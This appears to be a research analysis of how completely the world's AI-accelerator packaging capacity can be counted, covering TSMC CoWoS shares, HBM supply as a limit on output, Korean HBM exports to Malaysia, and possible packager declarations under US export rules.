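Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 98% of CoWoS supply in the fourth quarter of 2024, 99% in the first quarter of 2025, and 83%, 86% and 84% in the next three quarters. The first two figures are suspiciously high because they leave only 1–2% of TSMC's lines for every other customer, including makers of network chips, programmable chips and server processors.

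Missing capacity could inflate the shares if outside packagers handled some of the four designers' chips. At the midpoints of Epoch AI's anchors, TSMC could process about 129,000 wafers in the first quarter of 2025. To lower the share from 99% to 84%, outside companies would need to have packaged 19,000 wafers' worth of the four designers' chips in that quarter alone. ASE's full-process revenue implies only 6,000–8,000 wafers for all of 2025, and the best evidence about SJ and Samsung ties their lines to other designers. DIGITIMES reported Nvidia orders at Amkor, but no evidence suggests that Amkor packaged close to 19,000 wafers that quarter. Missing capacity probably explains a few percentage points at most.

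**Timing** could explain much more. Nvidia wrote down its stock of H20s, Hopper chips made for China, after the US restricted their export in April 2025. Epoch AI adds about 650,000 of these unsold chips to the quarters in which it thinks TSMC packaged them, and assumes 47% were packaged in the fourth quarter of 2024 and 53% in the first quarter of 2025. At 29 packages per wafer, they needed about 22,000 wafers, which account for about 10 percentage points of the 98% and 9 points of the 99%. If TSMC had packaged half of the chips in the third quarter of 2024 instead, the two shares would be about 93% and 94%.

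The assumed lag between packaging and sale matters less. Epoch AI uses eight weeks, within a range of six to ten. If a designer's sales grow by 20% in the next quarter, assuming a six-week lag instead of eight weeks lowers its estimated packaging demand for the current quarter by about 4%, and assuming ten weeks raises it by about 2%.

Error in the capacity estimate is also large enough to matter. With the high anchors, TSMC's capacity in the first quarter of 2025 would be about 137,000 wafers, and the 99% would fall to 93%. Epoch AI calls this quarter fragile because the four designers' demand exceeds supply in many of its simulations, which would be impossible if all the inputs were right and TSMC had packaged every chip.

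Timing and capacity error are therefore better explanations than missing lines. Both affect annual figures less, but the improvement is limited. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the four designers used more than 90% of CoWoS capacity in 2025, but its later estimate was 87%. Both estimates used the same year-end anchors, but the earlier one shifted the supply window by eight weeks instead of shifting the chips, which gave a smaller denominator of 580,000–625,000 wafers.

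### What the "Other" row can show

Epoch AI's "Other" row is the supply left after subtracting the four designers' demand. For CoWoS in 2025 this residual is about 13%, or 84,000 wafers. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, it can include demand from designers the explorer does not track, unused capacity, partners' inventory and errors in the model. Epoch AI gives roughly a 0% probability that the four designers' demand exceeded CoWoS supply over the full year, so some residual almost certainly existed.

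The residual sets an upper limit on TSMC's spare capacity. If all the residual wafers had been idle, TSMC could have packaged about 15% more chips for the four designers. The actual increase would have been smaller because other customers used some of those wafers.

The residual does not measure packaging capacity outside TSMC, and uncounted lines there can make it smaller. Suppose TSMC can package 100 wafers. The four designers use 90 wafers' worth of packaging, five of them at Amkor, and SJ packages six more for Huawei. TSMC then has 15 wafers of capacity left for others, but Epoch AI's method gives a residual of 10 because it also subtracts the five packaged at Amkor. SJ's six wafers do not affect the residual.

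HBM differs because Epoch AI's estimate of its supply covers the whole world. In the fourth quarter of 2024, the HBM residual was 36% of supply, or about $2.65 billion, which Epoch AI links to Chinese stockpiling before export controls. The CoWoS residual was 2% in the same quarter. Epoch AI says this residual could include Chinese accelerators, among other things, but it would not include any that SJ packaged.

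The four designers' share of capacity also depends on which total is used. Their 561,000 wafers are 87% of TSMC's 2025 capacity. If outside companies have 8% of world capacity, the world total is 701,000 wafers and the designers' share is 80%. Their share falls to 63% with DIGITIMES's implied capacity of 887,000 wafers, although much of that capacity did not make accelerators. The choice of total would noticeably change the result of the H200 export test.

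### When HBM makes the gap harmless

A reasonable objection is that none of this matters, because memory limits accelerator production more tightly than packaging does. The argument has four premises:

1. An accelerator that needs HBM cannot ship without it, so HBM supply caps output.
2. HBM was scarcer than packaging in the second half of 2025. The four designers used 92% and 97% of HBM supply in the third and fourth quarters, compared with 86% and 84% of CoWoS supply.
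3. Estimates of HBM supply are nearly complete, because three companies make almost all of it.
4. When HBM runs out first, extra packaging lines do not raise output, so leaving them out does no harm.

The premise that HBM caps output is sound for most accelerators. It does not cover chips with other memory, such as Huawei's Ascend 950PR.

The evidence that HBM was scarcer is weaker than the percentages suggest, because Epoch AI counts HBM as used when a designer buys it. Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026. Epoch AI's middle assumptions are that 75% of this was for data-centre chips, that half of that was HBM, and that Nvidia bought 70% of the HBM in the fourth quarter:

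$3.8 billion × 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.7 = $1.0 billion

That is 9% of the quarter's $11.2 billion HBM market. Without it, the four designers' share falls from 97% to about 88%, only four points above their share of CoWoS. Nvidia also held only about two weeks' supply of HBM, which was probably normal working stock rather than a surplus.

HBM was probably the tighter limit on accelerators in late 2025, although the shares alone do not prove it. Other evidence supports the claim better. Epoch AI reports that all three HBM suppliers were effectively sold out and that customers had offered to pay for new production lines at SK hynix. DIGITIMES expects worldwide memory revenue, of which HBM is only a part, to more than triple in 2026.

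The HBM estimate is also uncertain, because Epoch AI infers quarterly supply from revenue and market shares. It considers its figure for the fourth quarter of 2025 especially sensitive to inventory assumptions. For the full year, it gives about a 5% chance that the four designers' HBM demand exceeded its supply estimate. Still, an HBM estimate is less likely than a packaging estimate to miss a whole supplier.

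The objection could hold even though packaging was tight in 2026. Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026) reported in September that TSMC's two most advanced logic processes and CoWoS were all in short supply. But DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (2026) reports that TSMC gives accelerator customers priority and server processors move to the OSATs. TSMC's lines could therefore be full while HBM limited the number of accelerators, and the customers left waiting would be those whose processors need no HBM.

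The claim that extra lines do not raise output holds only while HBM supports fewer accelerators than TSMC can package. Suppose TSMC can package 100 accelerators and all companies together can package 110, as in the central case for 2026:

| Accelerators that HBM supports | Limit from HBM and TSMC's capacity | Limit from HBM and world capacity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95 | 95 | 95 |
| 105 | 100 | 105 |
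| 130 | 100 | 110 |

Omitting the other companies is harmless only in the first row.

The objection also assumes that designers receive HBM and packaging slots in matching proportions. Suppose one designer has HBM for 70 accelerators and slots for 90, while another has HBM for 25 and slots for 15. Together they have HBM for 95 accelerators and slots for 105, so HBM is scarcer overall, but they can make only 70 + 15 = 85 accelerators. If the second designer finds ten more slots at ASE or Amkor, output rises to 95. Nystedt relayed a claim that AMD had moved half of its orders to ASE, SPIL and Amkor because it could not get enough CoWoS. Those orders may mostly be for server processors, but a designer with spare HBM would have the same reason to use other packaging companies.

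The objection does not apply to late 2024 and early 2025, when Epoch AI thinks packaging was the main bottleneck. It is strongest from the second half of 2025 to 2027, when Epoch AI expects memory to remain scarce and the other companies' share of accelerator output is still modest. It is weak for the end of 2028, which is beyond Epoch AI's forecast and is when the capacity gap is largest. If HBM then supported 3.5 million accelerators a month, a TSMC-only count would give a maximum of 2.6 million, and actual output could be 35% higher.

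## How completely the world's packaging capacity can be known

The corrections in the previous section cover only documented packaging routes. Covering the rest would require a packaging census, a list of every line able to package AI accelerators and the capacity of each. No government or research firm publishes one, so analysts assemble a substitute from company accounts, trade statistics and press reports.

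### From a minimum to an upper limit

The total capacity of the known packaging lines is a minimum for the world's capacity, provided that each figure is right and no line is counted twice. Better data on those lines cannot set an upper limit, because it would not show whether other lines exist.

An upper limit on capacity needs a separate argument that the census has not missed anything large. That argument has to rest on an input that every line uses and that analysts can count without knowing where the lines are. Suppose a census lists lines that packaged 200,000 accelerators last month, and packagers worldwide used 1.76 million HBM stacks that month. At eight stacks per accelerator, that is enough memory for 220,000 accelerators, so lines missing from the census packaged at most 20,000.

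HBM supply limits how many AI chips can be packaged, but it doesn't show how much packaging capacity exists. An unlisted packaging line that stood idle all month used no HBM, yet it could start work the next month if memory became plentiful. A count of bonding machines would include the idle line, but also machines that package other products. An analyst can rely mainly on HBM to estimate past production, but also needs information about the machines to set a ceiling for next year.

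### What each kind of evidence shows

Company filings and earnings calls are the most reliable evidence, since listed companies face penalties for misleading investors, but each company chooses its own categories. ASE's full-process revenue and SJ Semiconductor's prospectus come closest to isolating the relevant work. Huawei is not listed and publishes nothing comparable.

Intel told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in its latest quarterly report that a shortage of substrates had kept it from meeting demand for data-centre processors, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Substrate shortages emerge as AI chip market's new bottleneck*. It then signed two supply agreements worth an estimated $5.3–6.1 billion, of which it plans to pay about $3.3 billion by the end of 2027. The size of these firm commitments is consistent with a large expansion, but the article includes no breakdown of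 the substrates between Intel's own Xeons and its customers' accelerators.

Analysts' surveys fill in what companies leave out, and several analysts often work from the same source. If five analysts each have a typical error of 20% and work independently, the average of their figures has a typical error of about 9%. If their errors are correlated, the typical error of the average is:

σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n)

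Here σ is each analyst's typical error, n is the number of analysts and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0.8, the average of the five estimates is typically off by 18%, barely better than one analyst's estimate. Correlations that high are plausible when the analysts all talk to the same equipment makers.

Sales of packaging tools are an early sign of new capacity, because factories buy machines well before they use them. SemiAnalysis' *ChipBook May '26 Edition* (2026), a monthly collection of trade and revenue charts, gives a lead of 6–18 months for chipmaking equipment. But the equipment categories are broad. China's imports of wire bonders, for example, rose by 93% over the year to April 2026, which SemiAnalysis interprets as investment in mainstream assembly. Wire bonders connect chips to their packages with fine metal wires and are not used to place HBM on an interposer.

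Even a perfect count of the right machines would give only a loose upper limit on packaging capacity. A wafer of 14 Blackwells, for example, needs 140 placements of dies and HBM stacks. If a bonding machine takes 20 seconds per placement and runs 85% of the time, it can fill about 790 wafers a month. At 10 seconds, it can fill nearly 1,600. Both speeds are hypothetical because packagers do not publish the real ones. A count based on import statistics would also miss second-hand machines and those made in the country where they are used.

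Substrates are more useful to track than their customs category suggests, because every CoWoS and EMIB package needs one and the largest accelerators need substrates that few other products use. LG Innotek has shown one for AI accelerators that measures more than 100 mm on each side. However, public production data do not separate substrates by size. SemiAnalysis found that Taiwan's unit output was roughly flat while the average price rose, because PCs account for most of the volume and data-centre chips for most of the growth in value.

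EMIB-T capacity is easier to determine, because only a handful of companies can make substrates with bridges inside them. If Unimicron and its two Japanese rivals reported how many good substrates they shipped, the total would be an upper limit on EMIB-T output across all assembly sites, including those of Amkor and ASE.

Teardowns identify who made the parts of a particular chip. They revealed that Baidu's P800 comes in two packages and that a Huawei 910C contained Korean memory, which the companies had not announced. But they provide little evidence of volume, because in practice investigators take apart only one or two units, not chosen at random. Even if they bought 20 units at random and found that the same company had packaged all of them, they could be 95% confident only that other companies packaged less than 14% of the total.

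Satellite images and building permits show where a plant is and how large it could become, but not what is inside. An analyst who had counted the capacity of Intel's Malaysian plant when its shell went up would have been years early. TrendForce's *Intel to Inject $208M in Malaysia to Expand Chip Packaging* (2025) reports that Intel announced the $7 billion packaging and test facility in 2021 and planned to start production in 2024. According to udn, in December 2026 Intel was still planning the opening ceremony, for January 2027.

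### The Korean memory shipped to Malaysia

Customs data cover shipments whether or not companies disclose them, and they are published quickly. On 22 June 2026, *6월 메모리 반도체 수출 '사상 최대' 경신 임박* (이, 2026) reported South Korea's memory exports for the first 20 days of that month. South Korea is the obvious place to look for HBM because two of the three main suppliers are Korean.

On 18 August 2026 udn reported, from SemiAnalysis's export data, that about $1.3 billion of HBM had gone to Malaysia while shipments to Taiwan had fallen below $3 billion. Industry analysts concluded that Intel must be packaging the HBM sent to Malaysia, since they knew of no other company there that could attach HBM on that scale. TrendForce relayed the story the next day, and DIGITIMES also reported the shift, but all three accounts rest on the same SemiAnalysis dataset.

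The Taiwanese and English reports gave neither a period nor a customs code. The period is easier to work out. The ChipBook is monthly, and its May edition covers exports in April. Its chart of Korean memory exports to Taiwan, Malaysia and the United States plots monthly values, smoothed over three months. The Taiwanese figure also looks too small to be a quarterly total. Taiwan bought $36.8 billion of Korean chips in 2025, or $3.1 billion a month, according to Kim, in *Taiwan’s share of Korean chip exports more than doubles*. A quarterly total below $3 billion would mean that trade had collapsed during a boom. The $1.3 billion is almost certainly one month's exports, probably July's, or a three-month average ending in that month.

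The code is harder to identify. The May chart is labelled "memory exports", but it probably doesn't cover all memory. South Korea exported $37 billion of memory in May 2026 by 이's figures. Taiwan took about a fifth of South Korea's chip exports in 2025, and the same share of May's memory exports would be about $7 billion, but the chart's scale stops at $4 billion.

South Korea's tariff code 8542.32.3000, a narrower memory category, fits better. It covers "multichip integrated circuits", according to Treayo's *What is the Korea import tariff for HS 85423230 (Multichip integrated circuits)*. DIGITIMES has used exports of multi-chip packages to track HBM since at least August 2025. SemiAnalysis doesn't state which code it uses in the May edition, but 8542.32.3000 is the most likely one.

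The "HBM-related" export category contains much more than HBM. *HBM 수출단가 두달새 31%↑… 8월 반도체 수출 ‘역대 최대’* (송, 2026) gives trade association figures for July of $10.1 billion for 132 million units, or $76 each. If every unit were an HBM stack, that month's exports would supply more than 16 million accelerators, while DIGITIMES expects the world to make 26 million in all of 2027. Many of the units are probably phone memory, which also stacks several dies in one package.

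The destinations lead to the same conclusion. Malaysia accounts for $1.3 billion of the category and Taiwan for $3 billion, which leaves $5.8 billion, more than half, for other countries. TSMC packages most of the world's accelerators, nearly all of them in Taiwan, so most of that $5.8 billion cannot be HBM.

#### From dollars to packages

Converting the $1.3 billion into accelerators requires a price per HBM stack. In the Epoch AI analysis *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*, Somala (2026) estimated that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent about $32 billion on HBM in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that they used 561,000 CoWoS wafers, so each wafer carried about $57,000 of HBM on average. A wafer of 14 Blackwells has 112 stacks and a wafer of 29 Hoppers has up to 174, which gives a price between $330 and $510 per stack.

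Prices were probably higher by July 2026. 송 reports $25 for an ordinary PC memory chip that holds one gigabyte. At that price per gigabyte, a 36 GB HBM stack would cost $900. The table uses $500 and $900 and assumes eight stacks per accelerator. It also allows for shipments that mix HBM with other products. If HBM cost $500 and everything else in the category averaged $50, HBM would make up about two fifths of July's value.

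| Share of the $1.3 billion that was HBM | Price per stack | HBM stacks | Accelerators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | $500 | 2.6 million | 325,000 |
| All | $900 | 1.4 million | 181,000 |
| Two fifths | $500 | 1.0 million | 130,000 |
| Two fifths | $900 | 0.6 million | 72,000 |

The two-fifths share is an average for all destinations, and Malaysia's could be anything from nothing to 100%.

#### Whether Intel could have packaged it

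Intel's reported foundry revenue is hard to reconcile with any row of the table. At ten accelerators per wafer, 325,000 accelerators a month would equal 32,500 CoWoS wafers, more than analysts expect Intel to manage with EMIB-T in 2027. At Epoch AI's CoWoS prices, that work would earn $1.2–1.7 billion a quarter, but Intel's foundry revenue from outside customers was about $0.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, for wafers and packaging together. Even packaging 72,000 accelerators a month, the smallest figure in the table, would bring in $260–370 million a quarter, leaving little of that revenue for other foundry work.

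Intel's outside revenue grew by roughly $0.1 billion between the second and third quarters, though the rounding error on that figure is large. If new packaging work accounted for all of that growth, Intel would have packaged the equivalent of 2,000–2,800 wafers a month, or 20,000–28,000 accelerators. The HBM for those accelerators would have cost $80–200 million a month, at most about a sixth of the $1.3 billion. This test may miss some packaging work, because packages take about two months to finish and Intel may have booked some of the revenue in the fourth quarter.

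In May 2026, DIGITIMES expected Intel's Malaysian facility and pilot lines to begin mass production in the second half of the year. The new plant was only starting up in December. Intel also has older packaging lines in Malaysia, as Castellano noted, but nobody has reported that they attach HBM in volume.

The connection with Intel also predates the August figures. In January AI Gossip (2026), an account on an investment site, reposted a note saying that the ChipBook tracked Korean HBM exports to Malaysia to follow Intel. The May edition calls exports to Malaysia and the United States a proxy for Intel's products and EMIB packaging. Choosing a proxy in advance is reasonable, but a rise in it does not independently confirm that it works. The May chart also combines Malaysia and the United States in one line, so if the August figure came from that line, part of the $1.3 billion went to the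 United States.

#### Other explanations

Higher prices could explain much of the rise. SemiAnalysis found that the value of Korean memory exports in April was 262% higher than a year earlier, while the combined weight of Korean, Chinese and Taiwanese memory exports had barely changed. If the goods sent to Malaysia followed the same pattern, $1.3 billion would buy what $360 million bought a year before, so an increase of that size would not require a new packaging line.

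Malaysia also has other uses for memory. Asia Business Daily's *Malaysia Ranks First in Korean Semiconductor Export Growth* describes packaging and testing work moving there from China and growing investment by Intel, Micron and Infineon. It adds that Chinese companies were entering South-East Asia to get round US sanctions. Some of the memory may therefore have left Malaysia again.

聯合新聞網 offers a third explanation, that the HBM went to Malaysia because TSMC's overflow was spreading to ASE, Amkor, Samsung and Intel. If so, the packages would still be additional to TSMC's, but an analyst would have to credit them to a different company. But the article does not identify a Malaysian line that attaches HBM, and neither ASE nor Amkor has announced one.

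Intel's own accelerators are weaker candidates. The Gaudi 3 carries eight HBM2E stacks, and SK hynix has worked with Intel on the memory for the Gaudi family, according to TrendForce's *Intel Reportedly Taps SK hynix’s Next-Gen HBM to Power Jaguar Shores* (2025). HBM2E is an older, cheaper generation, and sales on the scale shown in the table would be obvious in Intel's product revenue.

Sales to Taiwan may also have fallen without moving to Malaysia, because the whole "HBM-related" category fell by 20% in value and 27% in units between June and July. On 30 July, Wang (2026) reported the opposite trend in *South Korean chip exports increasingly flow to Taiwan for TSMC packaging*, with a growing share of Korean chips going to Taiwan. The two accounts may cover different months.

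The best argument for some diversion is that Taiwan appears to have received less HBM than TSMC's lines could use. TSMC's capacity was probably about 100,000 wafers a month in mid-2026. At $57,000 of HBM per wafer, full lines would need $5.7 billion of HBM a month. If the Korean companies supplied four fifths of it, their share would be $4.6 billion, well above the reported $3 billion. But TSMC could have been using up stock, some lines were packaging server processors, and some HBM may be shipped under another code.

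Published customs data could resolve most of this. The tariff records units and kilograms as well as value, so an analyst can compare the average price per unit of goods sent to each country. For Malaysia, an average near $500–900 would suggest HBM, and one near $50 would suggest phone memory. Weight provides a second check, because a bare stack of 121 mm² weighs about 0.2 grams, so a kilogram of HBM would be worth at least $2.5 million.

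Until someone publishes that comparison, a central estimate of accelerator output should add nothing for Malaysia. A strict upper bound can be calculated from Intel's accounts. If all of Intel's revenue from outside foundry customers had come from packaging, that revenue would have paid for 8,000–11,000 wafers a month, and 11,000 is a safe allowance for the third quarter of 2026.

### HBM accounting

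The same memory can test the whole census. If analysts know how much HBM the world's suppliers sold, they can subtract what went into accelerators they have already counted and what customers put into storage. The remainder limits the number of accelerators they have missed:

U ≤ (S − D − ΔK) ÷ h

U is the number of uncounted accelerators, S is the HBM supplied, D is the HBM used for counted accelerators (including stacks lost to packaging failures), ΔK is the increase in HBM inventories, and h is the HBM per accelerator.

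For 2025, Epoch AI takes S as $35 billion, from Micron's estimate of the market, and Somala's figure for the four main designers gives D as $32 billion, a difference of $3 billion. Epoch AI's assumptions imply that Nvidia held about $1.4 billion of unused HBM at the end of its financial year in January 2026. If Somala's figure excludes this stock and Nvidia built it up during the year, $1.6 billion of the difference remains. At $4,000 of HBM per accelerator, that would be enough for 400,000 accelerators.

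Huawei made about 800,000 Ascends that year, twice the supposed maximum, using HBM that Chinese companies had bought earlier. HBM inventories in China therefore fell while Nvidia's rose. By SemiAnalysis's figures, the Ascends of 2025 used about 5.8 million stacks, if a 910B has half as many as a 910C. SemiAnalysis also thinks Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in December 2024. Epoch AI's estimates leave $2.65 billion of HBM unexplained for that whole quarter. If both are right, those stacks cost at most $380 each. At that price, Huawei drew about $2.2 billion of HBM from inventory, which raises the remainder to $3.8 billion. Subtracting the HBM in Huawei's chips brings the amount available to all other unlisted designers back to $1.6 billion, or 5% of what the four main designers used.

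The calculation subtracts one large, uncertain number from another. Goldman Sachs put the 2025 HBM market at $36 billion, $1 billion more than Micron did, which alone would raise the $1.6 billion remainder by more than half. A 5% error in the estimate of the designers' spending would double the remainder or reduce it to zero. HBM accounting can therefore rule out an unknown producer a fifth the size of the four designers combined, whose chips would need more than $6 billion of memory, but not one a twentieth of their size.

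Sales by Micron, SK hynix and Samsung do not include Chinese HBM, and this omission is growing. CXMT is making small volumes of HBM3E, one generation behind those three companies, and products that use it could appear in 2027, according to 송.

The HBM check misses designs that don't use HBM, which seem to include Huawei's Ascend 950PR and Groq's accelerators. These designs still need processor dies, so counting advanced logic wafers is a better test for them.

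The check also counts chips, not packaging lines. If Amkor packages an Nvidia chip, the chip's memory is already in D, and the remainder does not show Amkor's role. Finding the lines requires knowing where the memory was delivered, which is why the Korean export data attracted so much interest. Those data do not cover Micron. *美 마이크론, HBM 생산능력 2배 확대…삼성·SK 격차 줄인다* (권, 2026) reports that Micron's HBM capacity was 40,000–50,000 wafers a month in 2025 and that the company plans to add up to 60,000 by the end of 2026. Micron makes some of its HBM in Taiwan, so stacks for TSMC may never be exported.

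### What governments already require

In January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the US rule that comes closest to a register of packagers, after TSMC-made dies had reached Huawei through an intermediary. The rule presumes that any logic chip a foundry makes on a process of about 16 nanometres or finer is a restricted AI processor. The foundry can overcome that presumption if, for example, BIS has approved the designer, or if an approved OSAT packages the chip and attests that the finished package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors.

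BIS published a list of about two dozen approved packaging companies, including ASE and Amkor, but the list doesn't include their capacities. The companies' attestations would not fill this gap even if BIS published them, because they cover chips below the threshold of 30 billion transistors, and leading accelerators have far more. An approved designer such as Nvidia also doesn't need the packager's attestation.

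The list still seemed to influence orders in 2026. 聯合新聞網, in its article on the Malaysian shipments, cited institutional investors who said that Nvidia and AMD had to choose packagers on a "white list" and that orders were concentrating at companies without Chinese ties. The article doesn't name the American rule, so this is only indirect evidence that the list remained in force, and BIS may have changed its terms since 2025. If designers keep to the list, a census outside China has fewer companies to investigate.

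According to Asia Business Daily's *Minimizing Impact on Korean Companies from US HBM Export Controls*, the separate US controls on HBM cover memory with a bandwidth density above 2 GB per second per square millimetre. This definition is far more precise than "multichip integrated circuits". BIS's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* (2025) lets some companies export the memory without a licence. They must have their headquarters in the United States or one of a group of close partners, and their ultimate parent cannot be in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

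American exporters that use this exception have to mark the shipment with a separate code, C71, under *New BIS License Type C71* (2024). The US government can pick those shipments out of its export records, but South Korea's tariff category doesn't allow this. Most HBM, however, goes directly from Asian factories to Asian packagers and never appears in American export filings. South Korea could contribute more to a census by giving HBM its own ten-digit tariff code, defined by the American density threshold. One month of data under that code would have been enough to answer the Malaysian question.

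### What is known about each route

A packager's declaration would be most useful if others could check it. For each site, the packager could state how many machines can attach HBM, how many wafers or panels the site bonded, how many HBM stacks it received and how many accelerators it shipped. Suppose a plant receives 1 million stacks in a quarter and ships 118,000 accelerators with eight stacks each, which accounts for 944,000 stacks. It reports another 30,000 in storage and 20,000 lost in failed packages. An inspector could look for the remaining 6,000, enough for 750 accelerators, in the storeroom and the scrap records.

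Governments have some leverage over the companies outside China. BIS could make such a declaration a condition of staying on its approved list. The companies would object that capacity is commercially sensitive and that several of them compete with TSMC for the same customers. BIS could partly meet that objection by keeping each company's figures confidential and publishing only a total for all sites, which would still replace most of the guesswork in the table below.

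In the table, "disclosed" means published by the company or its customer, and "estimated" means that the information comes from analysts, the press or a calculation. Samsung has the emptiest row of the established suppliers. *Samsung's packaging gap clouds chip comeback as TSMC, Intel push ahead* (Wang, 2026) calls advanced packaging a weak point in the company's AI business, which suggests a small operation but doesn't give its size.

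| Route | Location | Capacity | Utilisation | Product mix | Most useful declaration or inspection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TSMC CoWoS | Disclosed: mainly Taiwan | Estimated: 130,000 wafers a month at end of 2026 | Disclosed only as very tight | Estimated: mostly the four main designers | Wafers bonded at each site, with partners' work listed separately |
| ASE and SPIL, full process | Disclosed: mainly Taiwan | Estimated: output of 1,500–2,100 wafers a month in 2026; press figure up to 25,000 | Disclosed for the whole company: 80–85% | Estimated: mainly server and network chips | Wafers behind full-process revenue, and any CoW work for TSMC |
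| Amkor | Disclosed: South Korea; Arizona from 2028 | Estimated: 20,000 wafers a month by end of 2027 | Disclosed for the whole company: in the 70s, per cent | Estimated: mainly server processors | 2.5D output separate from other computing work; EMIB packages made for Intel |
| Intel EMIB and Foveros | Disclosed: New Mexico and Malaysia, with EMIB also at Amkor | Estimated: EMIB-T at 15,000–20,000 wafers' worth a month in 2027 | Unknown | Some customers disclosed; products estimated | Packages for outside customers; inspection of HBM received in Malaysia |
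| Samsung I-Cube | Estimated: South Korea | Unknown | Unknown | A few customers disclosed; volumes unknown | Wafers a month that can carry HBM |
| Powertech and Broadcom | Disclosed: Singapore, from 2028 | Estimated: about 6,000 wafers' worth a month | None yet | Unknown | Planned panels a month and package size |
| SJ Semiconductor | Disclosed: Jiangsu; Shanghai under construction | Disclosed for planned lines: 16,000 wafers a month; present output estimated at 2,500–3,700 | Unknown | Estimated: largely Huawei's Ascend | Present capacity and wafers by customer; inspection would need China's consent |
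| Other Chinese lines | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | A declaration that the lines exist; without one, teardowns and checks on HBM stocks |
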